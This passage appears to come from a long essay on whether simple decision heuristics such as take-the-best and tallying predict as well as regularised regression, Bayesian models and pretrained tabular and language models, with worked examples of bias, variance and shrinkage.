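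Ignoring information often does improve prediction. Brighton and Gigerenzer returned to the task of judging which of two German cities is larger, this time testing models only on new cities. They split the 83 cities at random into a training set and a test set 5,000 times. At nearly every size of training set, take-the-best was more accurate than its greedy version, logistic regression, a small neural network, a support vector machine and two other standard methods. An earlier study by Chater and colleagues had found that take-the-best did as well as its competitors only when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities. But that study included the training cities in the test, which favours models that memorise them.

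One artificial environment shows how take-the-best can do worse than its greedy version. The cases are the numbers from 0 to 7 written in binary, from 000 to 111, with the three digits as cues, and the task is to say which of two numbers is larger. The digits have non-compensatory weights of 4, 2 and 1, which ought to be ideal for take-the-best. The first digit is always right when it differs. Taken on its own, the second digit is right for 75% of the pairs it separates and the third for 62.5%. Take-the-best must tell these two validities apart in a small sample, and it will often get the order wrong. After the first digit, the greedy version looks only at pairs in which that digit is the same. The second digit is always right among these pairs, so the order is easy to find. Brighton and Gigerenzer used a version with six digits, in which the last two have validities of only 53% and 52%,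 and take-the-best did clearly worse than the greedy version.

The second environment is like a race with a marker after every kilometre, where each cue records whether a runner has passed a certain marker. Any marker that separates two runners shows who is ahead, so the order of the cues makes no difference. Take-the-best evaluates each marker on all the pairs in the training set. The greedy version discards pairs it has already settled, so it soon has hardly any left and must guess about the remaining markers. Take-the-best was much more accurate in this environment.

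Neither version had much bias in either environment, so nearly all of the difference came from variance. Take-the-best lost in the environment that seemed to suit it and won in the other. Brighton and Gigerenzer admit that predicting when a model will have low variance is much harder than predicting when it will have low bias. The theory is therefore a weak guide to choosing a method, and the safest way to find out whether a simple rule is good enough is to test it on new cases.

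They also concede that simplicity is only one way to reduce variance. Averaging the predictions of many models reduces it too, although the result is more complicated than any single model. The formula for prediction error therefore explains how a heuristic can beat a badly constrained model, but it gives no reason to expect heuristics to beat every complex one.

### Comparisons across many datasets

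The 20-dataset contest described earlier, which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999, was the first broad test of whether the favourable conditions are common enough. They fitted each method to half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where regression did worse than both tallying and take-the-best. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per comparison, while the other two methods used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result beforehand, experienced researchers expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, but it did 3 points better.

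Wang and colleagues report that take-the-best's advantage grew as the number of cases per cue fell, as the example with the weak cue would suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite similar conditions under which tallying tends to do better than regression: there are ten or fewer cases per cue, the cues are correlated, and even the best linear model explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome.

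Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), tested the methods on 63 datasets and examined how quickly each one learns. They start with the simplest thing a heuristic must learn, the direction of a cue. Suppose a cue points the right way in 80% of pairs, and someone infers its direction from one past pair. Their next prediction will be right if the cue points the right way in both pairs or the wrong way in both, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Going with the majority of three past pairs raises this to 0.74, and five pairs raise it to 0.77, out of a maximum of 0.80. For any cue, learning from a single pair gives at least 83% of the cue's maximum accuracy.

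On the real datasets, tallying was generally the most accurate method when there were only a few training pairs. It needs to learn only the cues' directions, so it has little to get wrong. The order changed once the methods could learn from half of each dataset:

| Method | Average accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART, a standard method for building decision trees | 74.6% |
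| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| The single best cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Take-the-best no longer beat regression, but it was only 0.4 percentage points behind. Perhaps more surprisingly, a method that uses only the single best cue, and guesses when the options don't differ on it, was just 1.3 points behind logistic regression.

These two contests compared pairs of cases, but the amount of data seems to matter in the same way when classifying one case at a time. Wang and colleagues report that in simulations by Luan and colleagues, fast-and-frugal trees with well-chosen exits could beat signal-detection models designed to make the best possible decisions, unless those models had around 500 cases to learn from. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer got similar results on real-world tasks in *Classification in the Wild* (2020).

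When trained on half of each dataset, take-the-best and standard statistical methods were nearly equal on average. The heuristics were clearly ahead in the 1999 result because the datasets were unusually small and the regression wasn't regularised. Şimşek and Buckmann's results support the claim that ignoring most of the cues usually reduces accuracy very little, which is still remarkable, but not the stronger claim that less is more in general. None of the datasets in the two contests had more than a few hundred cases, so we can't infer from them what happens with a hundred thousand.

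Gigerenzer's group also relies on examples from business. Shops can identify lost customers with a hiatus rule, which classifies customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared such rules with a statistical model of how often customers buy and when they leave. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and predicted the next 40. Brighton and Gigerenzer report that the model correctly classified 75% of a clothing retailer's customers, 74% of an airline's and 77% of a music seller's, while the hiatus rules correctly classified 83%, 77% and 77%. Experienced managers had set the cutoffs, so the rules had no variance from that sample of purchases, but they did contain knowledge that the model lacked. The simple rule did not really use less information in this case, because its cutoff summarized years of the managers'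 experience.

The 1/N rule, which divides an investor's money equally among N funds, has no cutoff to choose. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested it on seven investment problems against 14 models that used ten years of stock prices to work out the best division. Of the 15 methods, 1/N came first, second and fifth on three measures of performance, and no other method was consistently better.

### The stable-world principle

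Gigerenzer has turned these ideas into a general rule about when to trust complex models. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* calls it the stable-world principle: complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. In the slides for his talk *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer adds that simple models are likely to predict well in uncertain, changing situations.

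In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer distinguishes uncertainty from risk, where we know every possible outcome and its probability, as in roulette. Under uncertainty we can't even list everything that might happen, as when a company launches a new kind of product or a government plans a war. Records of more past wars may not help much in predicting the next one, whereas watching more spins of a roulette wheel will improve an estimate of its odds.

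Ignoring information can also reduce a kind of error that the formula for prediction error leaves out. In a stable world, variance shrinks as data accumulate, so the case for ignoring a useful cue weakens with every new observation. In a changing world, the pattern in the old data may no longer hold, and collecting more old data does not reduce the resulting error. Google Flu Trends, for example, had learned to associate flu with winter and missed the swine flu outbreak that began in the spring of 2009.

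But change doesn't always favour the simpler method. Suppose a forecaster has so much data that the estimate of 0.2 in the earlier example is exact, and then the world changes. If the true weight falls to zero, using the old weight adds 0.04 to the error and ignoring the cue adds nothing. If it reverses to −0.2, the old weight adds 0.16 and ignoring the cue adds 0.04. If it rises to 0.5, however, the old weight adds 0.09 and ignoring the cue adds 0.25. Ignoring the cue is better only if its new weight is below 0.1, half of what it was. So the stable-world principle also depends on the premise that when conditions change, weak cues tend to fade or reverse and seldom become stronger. That is plausible for cues that a computer has picked out of millions because they happened to fit the past, but less so for cues with a known causal link to the outcome, such as low blood pressure in a patient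 with sepsis.

The principle makes predictions that an evaluator could check. Complex models should have their largest leads over simple rules in domains like chess, where the rules are fixed and a computer can generate as many games as it needs. Their leads should be small or absent in predicting epidemics, elections and individual behaviour. On any one task, a complex model's lead should also shrink when the evaluator moves from an out-of-sample test to an out-of-population test, which is the kind Gigerenzer asks for.

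## The statistical reply that weak information should be weighted, not ignored

Many statisticians agree with Gigerenzer that overfitting is a problem, but not that the solution is to ignore weak information. The forecaster with the weak cue was choosing mainly between using the cue's estimated weight in full and dropping the cue. These statisticians would keep the cue and shrink its estimated weight towards zero, which is the simplest form of regularisation.

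With a true weight of 0.2 and 10 past cases, trusting the estimate added 0.10 to the expected squared error and ignoring the cue added 0.04. Suppose the forecaster instead multiplies the estimate by a fraction c. The variance falls to 0.10c², since halving an estimate quarters its variance. But the shrunken weight is now too small by 0.2(1 − c) on average, so the total added error is

0.10c² + 0.04(1 − c)²

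Free estimation sets c = 1, and ignoring the cue sets c = 0. The sum is smallest when c = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or about 0.29, where the added error is about 0.029.

| Past cases | Error added by estimating freely | Error added by ignoring the cue | Error added with the best shrinkage | Fraction of the estimate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.029 | 29% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 50% |
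| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 80% |

With several cues, the standard method is ridge regression. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on past cases, while ridge regression minimises

squared error on past cases + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

With one standardised cue and n cases, ridge regression with penalty θ keeps a fraction n / (n + θ) of the ordinary estimate. A penalty of zero gives ordinary regression, and an infinite penalty reduces the cue's weight to zero. In the example, the best penalty is 25 whatever the sample size, because the fraction kept already rises with n, from 10/35 with 10 cases to 100/125 with 100. A related method, the lasso, penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so statisticians sometimes ignore cues too.

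Bayesian statisticians interpret the penalty as a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing the data. Ridge regression corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and a narrower bell means a larger penalty. A penalty of 25 is right for someone who expects weights of around 0.2, positive or negative.

The best penalty depends on the true weight, which the forecaster doesn't know. If the forecaster uses the estimated weight instead, the expected added error with 10 cases is about 0.061. That is better than estimating without a penalty but worse than ignoring the cue, because when a sample gives too large an estimate, the forecaster also shrinks it too little.

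Experience with similar problems can help. A forecaster who expects weights of around 0.3 would keep 47% of the estimate and add only 0.034 to the error. Expecting any size up to about 0.36 works better than ignoring the cue, but expecting 0.5 would add 0.054, which is worse than ignoring it. With more data, the forecaster could use cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the past cases with several penalties and keeping the penalty that best predicts the rest. Ten cases are too few to set many aside for this test.

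### Tallying and take-the-best as extreme priors

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) extends this reasoning from ignoring one cue to whole heuristics. It presents two families of Bayesian models that range from something like ordinary regression to a heuristic, depending on the strength of the prior.

The first family, the half-ridge model, assumes that the forecaster already knows which direction each cue points. The prior is therefore half a bell curve, which rules out weights with the wrong sign. As the prior narrows, the data matter less and the weights become small and equal. If the full bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, a small sample will hardly move the weights, and each will average about 0.008. A choice between two cases depends only on which has the larger weighted sum, so equal weights of 0.008 lead to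 the same choices as tallying, which gives every cue a weight of 1.

The second family can become either tallying or take-the-best. Its prior suppresses information from the data about how the cues overlap, but not about how each cue relates to the outcome. With an infinitely strong prior, a yes-or-no cue with validity v gets a weight of 2v − 1. For the invented sepsis patients, the weights are 0.80 for confusion, 0.58 for low blood pressure and 0.33 for fast breathing. The model is take-the-best if the cue with the largest weight among those that differ decides alone, and tallying if every cue gets one vote. With no prior, both versions make the same choices as ordinary regression.

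Parpart and her colleagues tested both families on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the half-ridge family, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 datasets and at every training size. In the second family, they reproduced the less-is-more effect. After 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 datasets and take-the-best did so in 18. But intermediate priors did better still, in all 20 datasets for the tallying version and usually for the take-the-best version.

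Regression beat tallying in the half-ridge family, where regression could not get the direction of a cue wrong. This suggests that wrong signs caused much of ordinary regression's poor performance on small samples. An expert who knows that low blood pressure indicates higher risk can build that direction into a regression model and still use the other cues.

Parpart and colleagues conclude that the strong version of less-is-more, in which throwing information away is the best policy, is false. Their theoretical argument holds for a Bayesian model whose assumptions are correct, but Gigerenzer's case is about situations in which nobody knows the correct assumptions. In their simulations, Parpart and colleagues measured the test accuracy of 21 prior strengths and saw where it peaked, so they didn't have to choose a strength in advance. This shows that there is a better model between the extremes,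 but not that someone with 10 comparisons could find it. In the single-cue example, that is the difference between an added error of 0.029 and one of 0.061.

The search may be easier than this suggests, because the best strength within each dataset was roughly the same at all training sizes, much as the best penalty in the example was always 25. Someone who has found a good strength for one problem could therefore keep using it as data accumulate, although it might not suit a different problem.

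Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, try to make a badly chosen penalty less costly. They object that zero is often a silly place to shrink towards. Nobody would start from the assumption that the builders' experience has no bearing on the quality of a new house. Their method first fits tallying or take-the-best to the training data and then penalises a regression for departing from it:

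squared error on past cases + θ × (sum of the squared differences from the heuristic's weights)

The weak cue shows why this can work. A forecaster who assumed a weight of 0.3 added only 0.01 to the error, less than the best possible shrinkage towards zero would add. Shrinking the estimate towards 0.3 instead can lower the added error to 0.009. If the penalty is too strong, the added error can't rise above 0.01, because the forecaster ends up with the original guess.

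Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested the method on the same 20 datasets with 50 training comparisons. The models that shrank towards a heuristic stayed accurate at every penalty. Ordinary ridge regression did well overall but lost accuracy when the penalty was large, falling to chance in one dataset. This drop is odd because shrinking all the weights in the same proportion doesn't change which of two cases has the higher sum. It may partly reflect how the software handled weights close to zero. Shrinking towards a scrambled set of regression weights was not robust, so the heuristics contributed something that an arbitrary starting point did not. The method gave similar results in classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant.

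### Whether the early contests used weak competitors

If regularisation is the standard remedy for overfitting, then beating unregularised regression on a few dozen cases is not much of an achievement. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, were among the first to compare take-the-best with other kinds of methods. This was the German cities study in which take-the-best led only when training data were scarce. Its four competitors came from psychology and machine learning: two methods that judged a new pair of cities by its similarity to stored pairs, a small neural network, and the decision-tree program C4.5.

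Chater and colleagues thought the task discriminated poorly between methods because many reached similar accuracy. They had done little to tune the competitors. They used the first settings they tried for the neural network, but chose one similarity model's setting by its test score, which favoured that model. In a footnote, they mention simulations by Persson and Juslin (1999) on the same task, in which ridge regression and another similarity-based method both beat take-the-best when data were scarce. A regularised model could therefore beat take-the-best on the task that made it famous, even with the small samples that should suit it.

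Later tests used more datasets and stronger competing methods. Buckmann and Şimşek (2017), in *Decision Heuristics for Comparison*, compared heuristics with methods including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two classes. Across 56 real-world datasets, the heuristics were on average only a few percentage points behind the best method. In many datasets, a heuristic was the most accurate method for at least some training set sizes.

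Simple models did better when the task was to predict a number. In *Simple Regression Models*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2017) tested them on 60 datasets. Models such as equal-weights regression routinely beat state-of-the-art regression methods, especially with small training sets. At least one simple model predicted well in nearly every dataset, but no single one did so in all of them, so a forecaster would have to know which to use. Choosing among fixed rules is therefore another form of the statisticians' problem of choosing a penalty.

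The early victories over regression are therefore better evidence about ordinary regression than about the merits of ignoring cues. The later results better support using heuristics as baselines. A rule that comes within a few points of a random forest is a demanding standard for any larger system, even if a well-tuned statistical model would be a slightly higher one.

### What a fixed rule still has to offer

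Supporters of heuristics reply that a rule with nothing to tune avoids the problem of the unknown penalty. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that the recency heuristic has no free parameters, so it can't overfit and needs no training data. The same is true of the 1/N rule, and of tallying when the directions of the cues are known. But take-the-best has to learn the order of its cues, and some fast-and-frugal trees have cutoffs chosen from data, so these can overfit.

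A short rule is also more transparent than a ridge regression with many weights. As a compromise, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest describing a fitted model by how it departs from the heuristic it started from.

Saving effort is a good reason to ignore a cue only if collecting the cue takes substantial time or money. Chater and colleagues note that take-the-best is faster than regression on a machine that looks up one cue at a time, but not necessarily on one that processes them all at once. With 10 cases, the best shrinkage lowers the total error in the example from 1.04 to 1.029, about 1%. If the cue were a blood test, a hospital might reasonably decide that this improvement didn't justify the time or money.

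The most important reply is that conditions can change after a model is tuned. Suppose a hospital has averaged 100 admissions a week for years, and the average suddenly rises to 150. A model tuned on the old data might forecast a value halfway between last week's figure and the long-run average. After the first week at 150, it would forecast 125, while the recency heuristic would forecast 150. Cross-validation on the old data could not have revealed this problem, because those data contain no such jump. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite an analysis by Castle, who commented on their work, in which the recency heuristic had no bias after an undetected shift of this kind, while the model that would have been best without a shift was biased. But Castle also cites cases in which complex models adapted better than simple ones.

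Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own data on flu partly support the statisticians. They forecast the weekly percentage of doctor visits in the United States that were related to flu, using a method proposed by Green:

forecast = last value + λ × (last value − the value before it)

Here the latest trend is the weak cue. The recency heuristic ignores it (λ = 0), and a second heuristic assumes it will continue in full (λ = 1). The best λ estimated from 2004 to 2007 data was 0.44. Over the following eight years, the mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points when the trend was ignored, 0.19 when it was used in full and 0.17 when it was given the estimated weight. A weight learned from three years of data therefore still reduced error in later years, which included the swine flu outbreak. The exact weight mattered little, however, because the error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 for every λ from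 0 to 1, so the simplest rule gave up only a little accuracy.

### Two attempts to unite the positions

Chater and colleagues argued that the success of take-the-best needs to be explained in terms of rational inference. Aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing even though the bird does no calculations, and probability theory might explain a heuristic in the same way. Extreme priors are one such explanation, and two recent papers offer others.

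In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) derives take-the-best from uncertainty about how reliable one's own evidence is. The derivation uses active inference, a theory in which agents act to minimise expected free energy. Each further cue gives the agent information about the world, which lowers expected free energy. But it also commits the agent more firmly to a view of its own reliability, which the theory penalises. Bogdan proves that if the agent's prior about reliability has heavy tails, meaning that it assigns non-negligible probability to extreme values, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of highly valid cues. Under a further condition called Descending Dominance, this policy makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best.

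The result depends heavily on the penalty for commitment. An agent that cared only about accuracy and had the right prior would face no such penalty, and Parpart and colleagues' argument for using every cue would still apply to it. Bogdan therefore shows that ignoring cues can be the best policy for an agent with a particular goal, not that it makes predictions more accurate.

Bogdan also tested the theory on seven language models, treating each step of written reasoning as a cue. The questions included forecasts of one-off events and ethical dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on these uncertain questions by about 17 percentage points (95% credible interval 8 to 26), but not on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and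 absent or reversed in the two weakest models. These results fit the theory, but a reasoning step is not obviously a cue. Longer reasoning may just lead a model to abandon a good answer, and accuracy is hard to define for an ethical dilemma.

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, start from the environment instead. They had a language model invent about 10,000 tasks of each kind, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. They then trained a neural network across these tasks until it could learn a new one from a few examples without changing its weights. The network got its prior from the other tasks, without anyone programming in a heuristic. Pretraining might help a large model in the same way.

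The network learned shortcuts that resemble people's. About 75% of the invented tasks with one input and one output were linear, mostly with rising lines that passed near zero. The network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and when it had to extrapolate, its guesses were too low, as people's are. In the categorization tasks, only a few cues mattered much, so ignoring the rest should do little harm. Across 15 experiments, the network predicted people's responses better than several established psychological models.

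This account assumes that the invented tasks resemble the ones people face. Jagadish and colleagues compared the invented tasks with collections of real datasets and found similar amounts of noise, linearity and overlap between cues. But a language model learns from what people write, so its tasks may partly reflect what people believe about the world. That would make it easier for the network to match human behaviour. The experiments also scored the network on how well it predicted people, and people's shortcuts may be less accurate than a well-regularised regression.

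## The case for large pretrained models

Nearly all the models in the contests described so far learned from scratch, using a small table of cases whose cues someone had already chosen. In the German cities task, for example, researchers had decided to record whether a city had a top-division football team. Defenders of large pretrained models answer that a model no longer has to start from scratch or rely on cues chosen in advance. A language model has already been trained on text about diseases, so it doesn't have to learn from 30 cases that low blood pressure is dangerous. It can also process a doctor's notes or a photograph and find cues that nobody has put into a table.

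If that is right, Gigerenzer and his statistical critics are arguing about how to cope with a shortage of data that pretraining relieves. A pretrained model could even learn which side's approach suits each kind of problem. After seeing thousands of problems of one kind, it can learn to ignore weak cues if they are usually worthless, or to give them a little weight if they usually help a little. This works only if a model with millions of parameters does not overfit simply because it is large, and if what it learned elsewhere applies to the new cases.

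### Why a larger model can overfit less

The error in the London temperature example fell and then rose as the curves became more flexible, tracing the U shape found in statistics textbooks. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed that the error can fall a second time if a researcher keeps adding parameters. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues called this double descent.

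In one experiment, models learned to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 images. Each model computed a number of random features of an image and learned a weight for each feature. With fewer features than images, the test error followed the usual U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as features were added. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough weights to fit every training image exactly but did no better than guessing on the test images. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

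At the peak, only one set of weights fits all the training images, and the weights have to be extreme to reproduce every accident in the data. Beyond the peak, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, so the training method determines which one is used. Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the only past case has an outcome of 2 and every cue equals 1. With one cue, the weight must be 2. With two cues, the smallest weights that fit are 1 and 1, and with four cues they are 0.5 each. The fit is perfect every time, but the sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 2 to 1. Smaller weights usually produce a smoother curve, which is less likely to swing wildly between the known cases.

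Double descent refutes the rule of thumb that a model with more parameters than cases must predict badly, but the formula that splits prediction error into bias and variance still holds. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) adds that studies of double descent had measured only total error, which can fall while variance rises if bias falls faster. The explanation for double descent also supports the statisticians' view. Choosing the smallest weights that fit the data is what ridge regression does as its penalty approaches zero, so these huge models are still regularised, although nobody set a penalty.

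Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks and in random forests, where averaging many trees smooths the fitted function. But these models were trained on thousands of cases from the same source as the test cases. Double descent therefore removes an objection to large models, but it doesn't show that a large model would beat a three-question tree on 30 patients.

### Models pretrained for small tables

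A more direct test comes from TabPFN, a neural network built for the kind of small table on which heuristics became known for doing well. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial datasets. For each dataset, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, generated cases from it, and picked some variables as cues and another as the outcome. The program then hid some of the outcomes, and TabPFN learned to predict them. Given a real table of past cases with known outcomes and new cases without them, the trained network predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass, without changing its weights.

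Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN's predictions as approximately Bayesian. Parpart and colleagues wrote their prior as a formula, whereas TabPFN learned its prior from what its invented training datasets have in common. That prior seems to include the expectation that some cues are useless, because adding columns of shuffled numbers to a table made TabPFN's predictions only slightly worse.

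TabPFN was tested on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 cases, mainly against boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On the classification tasks, TabPFN scored 0.939 and CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree programs, scored 0.752, both with default settings. These scores exaggerate the difference, because they are AUCs rescaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the best and worst methods were 0.02 apart in AUC, a lead of 0.187 would be an AUC difference of less than 0.004. A more informative result is that TabPFN matched CatBoost with half as many training cases.

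A successor, TabPFN-3, followed in May 2026. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the model's maker, Prior Labs, gives it a win rate of at least 80% against tuned boosted trees on a benchmark of 51 datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) shows the size of the wins, which a win rate doesn't. It compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost and simple regression on two tasks: predicting which borrowers will default and what share of a defaulted loan the lender will lose. R² is the share of the variation in losses that a model explains.

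| Task | Cases | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defaults (AUC) | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Who defaults, if 15% do (AUC) | Tens of thousands | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Who defaults, if 0.25% do (AUC) | Tens of thousands | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Share of the loan lost (R²) | 130 | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.169 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost in predicting defaults shrank from 0.023 to 0.009 when the number of cases rose to 30,000. Its lead in predicting losses shrank from 0.124 with 130 cases to 0.026 with 4,600. This is the best evidence for the third position, because pretraining helped most when data were scarce, which is when ignoring cues is supposed to improve predictions.

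TabPFN-3 was worse than logistic regression at predicting how many borrowers would default overall. Its average forecast was too low in all 14 default datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.1. A bank that used TabPFN-3's forecasts to set its reserves would set aside too little, though it could tolerate the error if it only ranked applicants.

Medical results are less favourable. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, ran TabPFN-2.5 on 12 tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. It lost to the best of 12 standard models in 10 tasks, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. The comparison was somewhat unfair to TabPFN because they picked the best rival for each task after seeing the scores. The winners were always boosted trees or random forests, so the result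 is little evidence in favour of logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports a similar split for TabPFN-3. It beat two boosted-tree programs on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828 for the better one), heart disease and breast cancer, but was behind on two large intensive-care databases (0.792 against 0.819 on one).

The latest version is TabPFN-3.5, which Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) developed at Prior Labs. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) compared it with a penalised logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks he had set himself. In 44 of 48 scenarios, with 200 to 3,000 patients and eight cues, the two models' risk estimates were about equally close to the truth. TabPFN-3.5 was clearly better in the other four, all of which had 200 patients and about six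 bad outcomes. Ebrahim also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with up to 30 cues. Depending on the version, pretrained models were clearly better in 25% to 38% of these, mostly those with few patients and many cues, and clearly worse in none.

Pretraining therefore reduces the errors that come from small samples, but a penalised regression with a few hundred cases and a handful of cues is often nearly as good. None of these studies tested take-the-best, tallying or a fast-and-frugal tree. A heuristic might have done nearly as well, since Şimşek and Buckmann's best single cue came within 1.3 percentage points of logistic regression, but they used different datasets and a different measure of accuracy.

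Prior Labs reports one comparison with a simple rule, a seasonal recency heuristic that repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. A version of TabPFN-3 for forecasting had a skill score of 31% against this baseline across 100 tasks, while Chronos-2, a rival pretrained model, scored 36%.

### How many cases pretraining is worth

TabPFN's pretraining covers what tables tend to look like, but nothing about loans or patients. Language models' pretraining does cover such subjects, and in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) propose a way to measure how much this helps. A language model's equivalent sample size is the smallest number of training cases a task-specific model needs to predict at least as well as the language model. To estimate it, they divide a dataset into blocks of, say, 50 people, train the task-specific model on one block at a time,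 test it on everyone else and average the errors. They repeat this with larger blocks until the average error is as low as the language model's.

They applied the measure to a long-running survey of American households. They turned each person's record into a short description, for example of a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child and 14 years of education. They asked ChatGPT-4 whether this person owned a home, drank or smoked, and how much he earned per hour. The sample sizes below are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, so the true values may be higher.

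| Outcome | ChatGPT-4's error | Cases a penalised regression needs | Cases a random forest needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 24% wrong | At least 676 | At least 590 |
| Drinks | 40% wrong | At least 59 | At least 41 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean squared error) | At least 20 | At least 17 |
| Smokes | 23% wrong | At least 1 | At least 1 |

For home ownership, ChatGPT-4 did as well as a model trained on more cases than almost any dataset in the 1999 contest contained. For smoking, Gao and colleagues could not rule out that a model trained on a single person would do as well as ChatGPT-4. Such a model is a trivial rule, because it can only repeat that person's answer for everybody. ChatGPT-4's error rates for the two questions were almost the same, so the error rates alone would not have shown this difference.

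The measure depends on the wording of the question and on the competitor, and a badly chosen competitor would make any language model look knowledgeable. ChatGPT-4 is also several generations old, so newer models' knowledge may be worth more cases. The method should carry over, and perhaps so should the finding that a model's knowledge can be worth hundreds of cases on one question and nothing measurable on another question about the same people.

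### When knowledge transfers

The value of pretraining depends on how many cases it adds and whether cues have the same weights in those cases. For the weak cue with a true weight of 0.2, estimating the weight from 10 cases added 0.10 to the error, while ignoring the cue added 0.04. If pretraining supplies the equivalent of 200 more cases in which the cue has the same weight, the error added by estimating it falls to 1/210, or about 0.005. This is far less than the error added by ignoring the cue or by shrinking the weight estimated from the original 10 cases.

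Now suppose the weight in those 200 cases was 0.5, higher by 0.3 than in the new setting. The estimate from all 210 cases will average 0.49 and be too high by 0.29. The added error is then about 0.086, more than twice the cost of ignoring the cue. With n cases from the new setting, m borrowed ones and a gap of d between the two weights,

added error = (m / (m + n))² × d² + 1 / (m + n)

Adding borrowed cases raises the first term, squared bias, toward d² and reduces the second, variance. With a huge amount of borrowed data, the added error is therefore about d², and using the cue beats ignoring it only if the gap is smaller than the weight itself. Here the borrowed weight would have to lie between 0 and 0.4.

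Borrowing data works better than using the new cases alone if d² is less than 1/n + 1/m. With 10 new cases and 200 borrowed ones, the gap d can be up to 0.32. With 100 new cases, it can be only 0.12, so the more local data a forecaster has, the more similar the borrowed data must be.

In the same example, the borrowed estimate on its own adds d² + 1/m to the error, and an estimate from N local cases adds 1/N. The equivalent sample size of the borrowed cases is therefore 1 / (d² + 1/m) local cases.

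| Gap between the weights | Added error with 200 borrowed and 10 local cases | Local cases that 200 borrowed ones are worth | Local cases that unlimited borrowed ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 200 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 22 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | 11 | 11 |

If the gap is 0.3, a million borrowed cases are worth no more than 11 local ones. Gao and colleagues point out that their measure works for any fixed prediction rule, so it also applies to heuristics. Ignoring the cue is worth 25 local cases, and using an expert's rough guess of 0.3 for its weight is worth 100.

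Defenders of large models can reply that a language model does not pool all its training data. If the question mentions Tennessee, the model's answer may depend mainly on training data about Tennessee, which would make the gap smaller. That is plausible, but an evaluator has to measure how well this works on a given task.

Experiments with tabular models support the point that models do better when their training and test tasks are similar. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN further on one set of wavy curves and tested it on another, and it did better the more alike the two sets were. The content of the training tasks matters too. Jagadish and colleagues compared their network, trained on tasks written by a language model, with one trained on tasks generated by a hand-made formula. The second network's squared error was nearly twice as large when predicting how people would extend a curve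 beyond the data they had seen.

Ebrahim also tested what happens when the population changes. In data from a large stroke trial, 80% of the patients used for training died or were left dependent on care, compared with 55% of those used for testing. The pretrained models and the logistic regression all overestimated the risk, and their predictions were off by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly worse than the regression. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 patients in the new population reduced the error to about two points for every model. TabPFN could not have learned from pretraining on synthetic tables that the new patients were healthier, so more pretraining would not have replaced the data from those patients.

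### Memorised answers

A pretrained model may also do well because its training data included the answers. Many test datasets have been on the internet for years, and a language model trained on one can reproduce an outcome instead of predicting it. Its score would then not measure how well it predicts outcomes for future patients. A heuristic with three cues avoids this problem because it is too simple to memorize individual outcomes.

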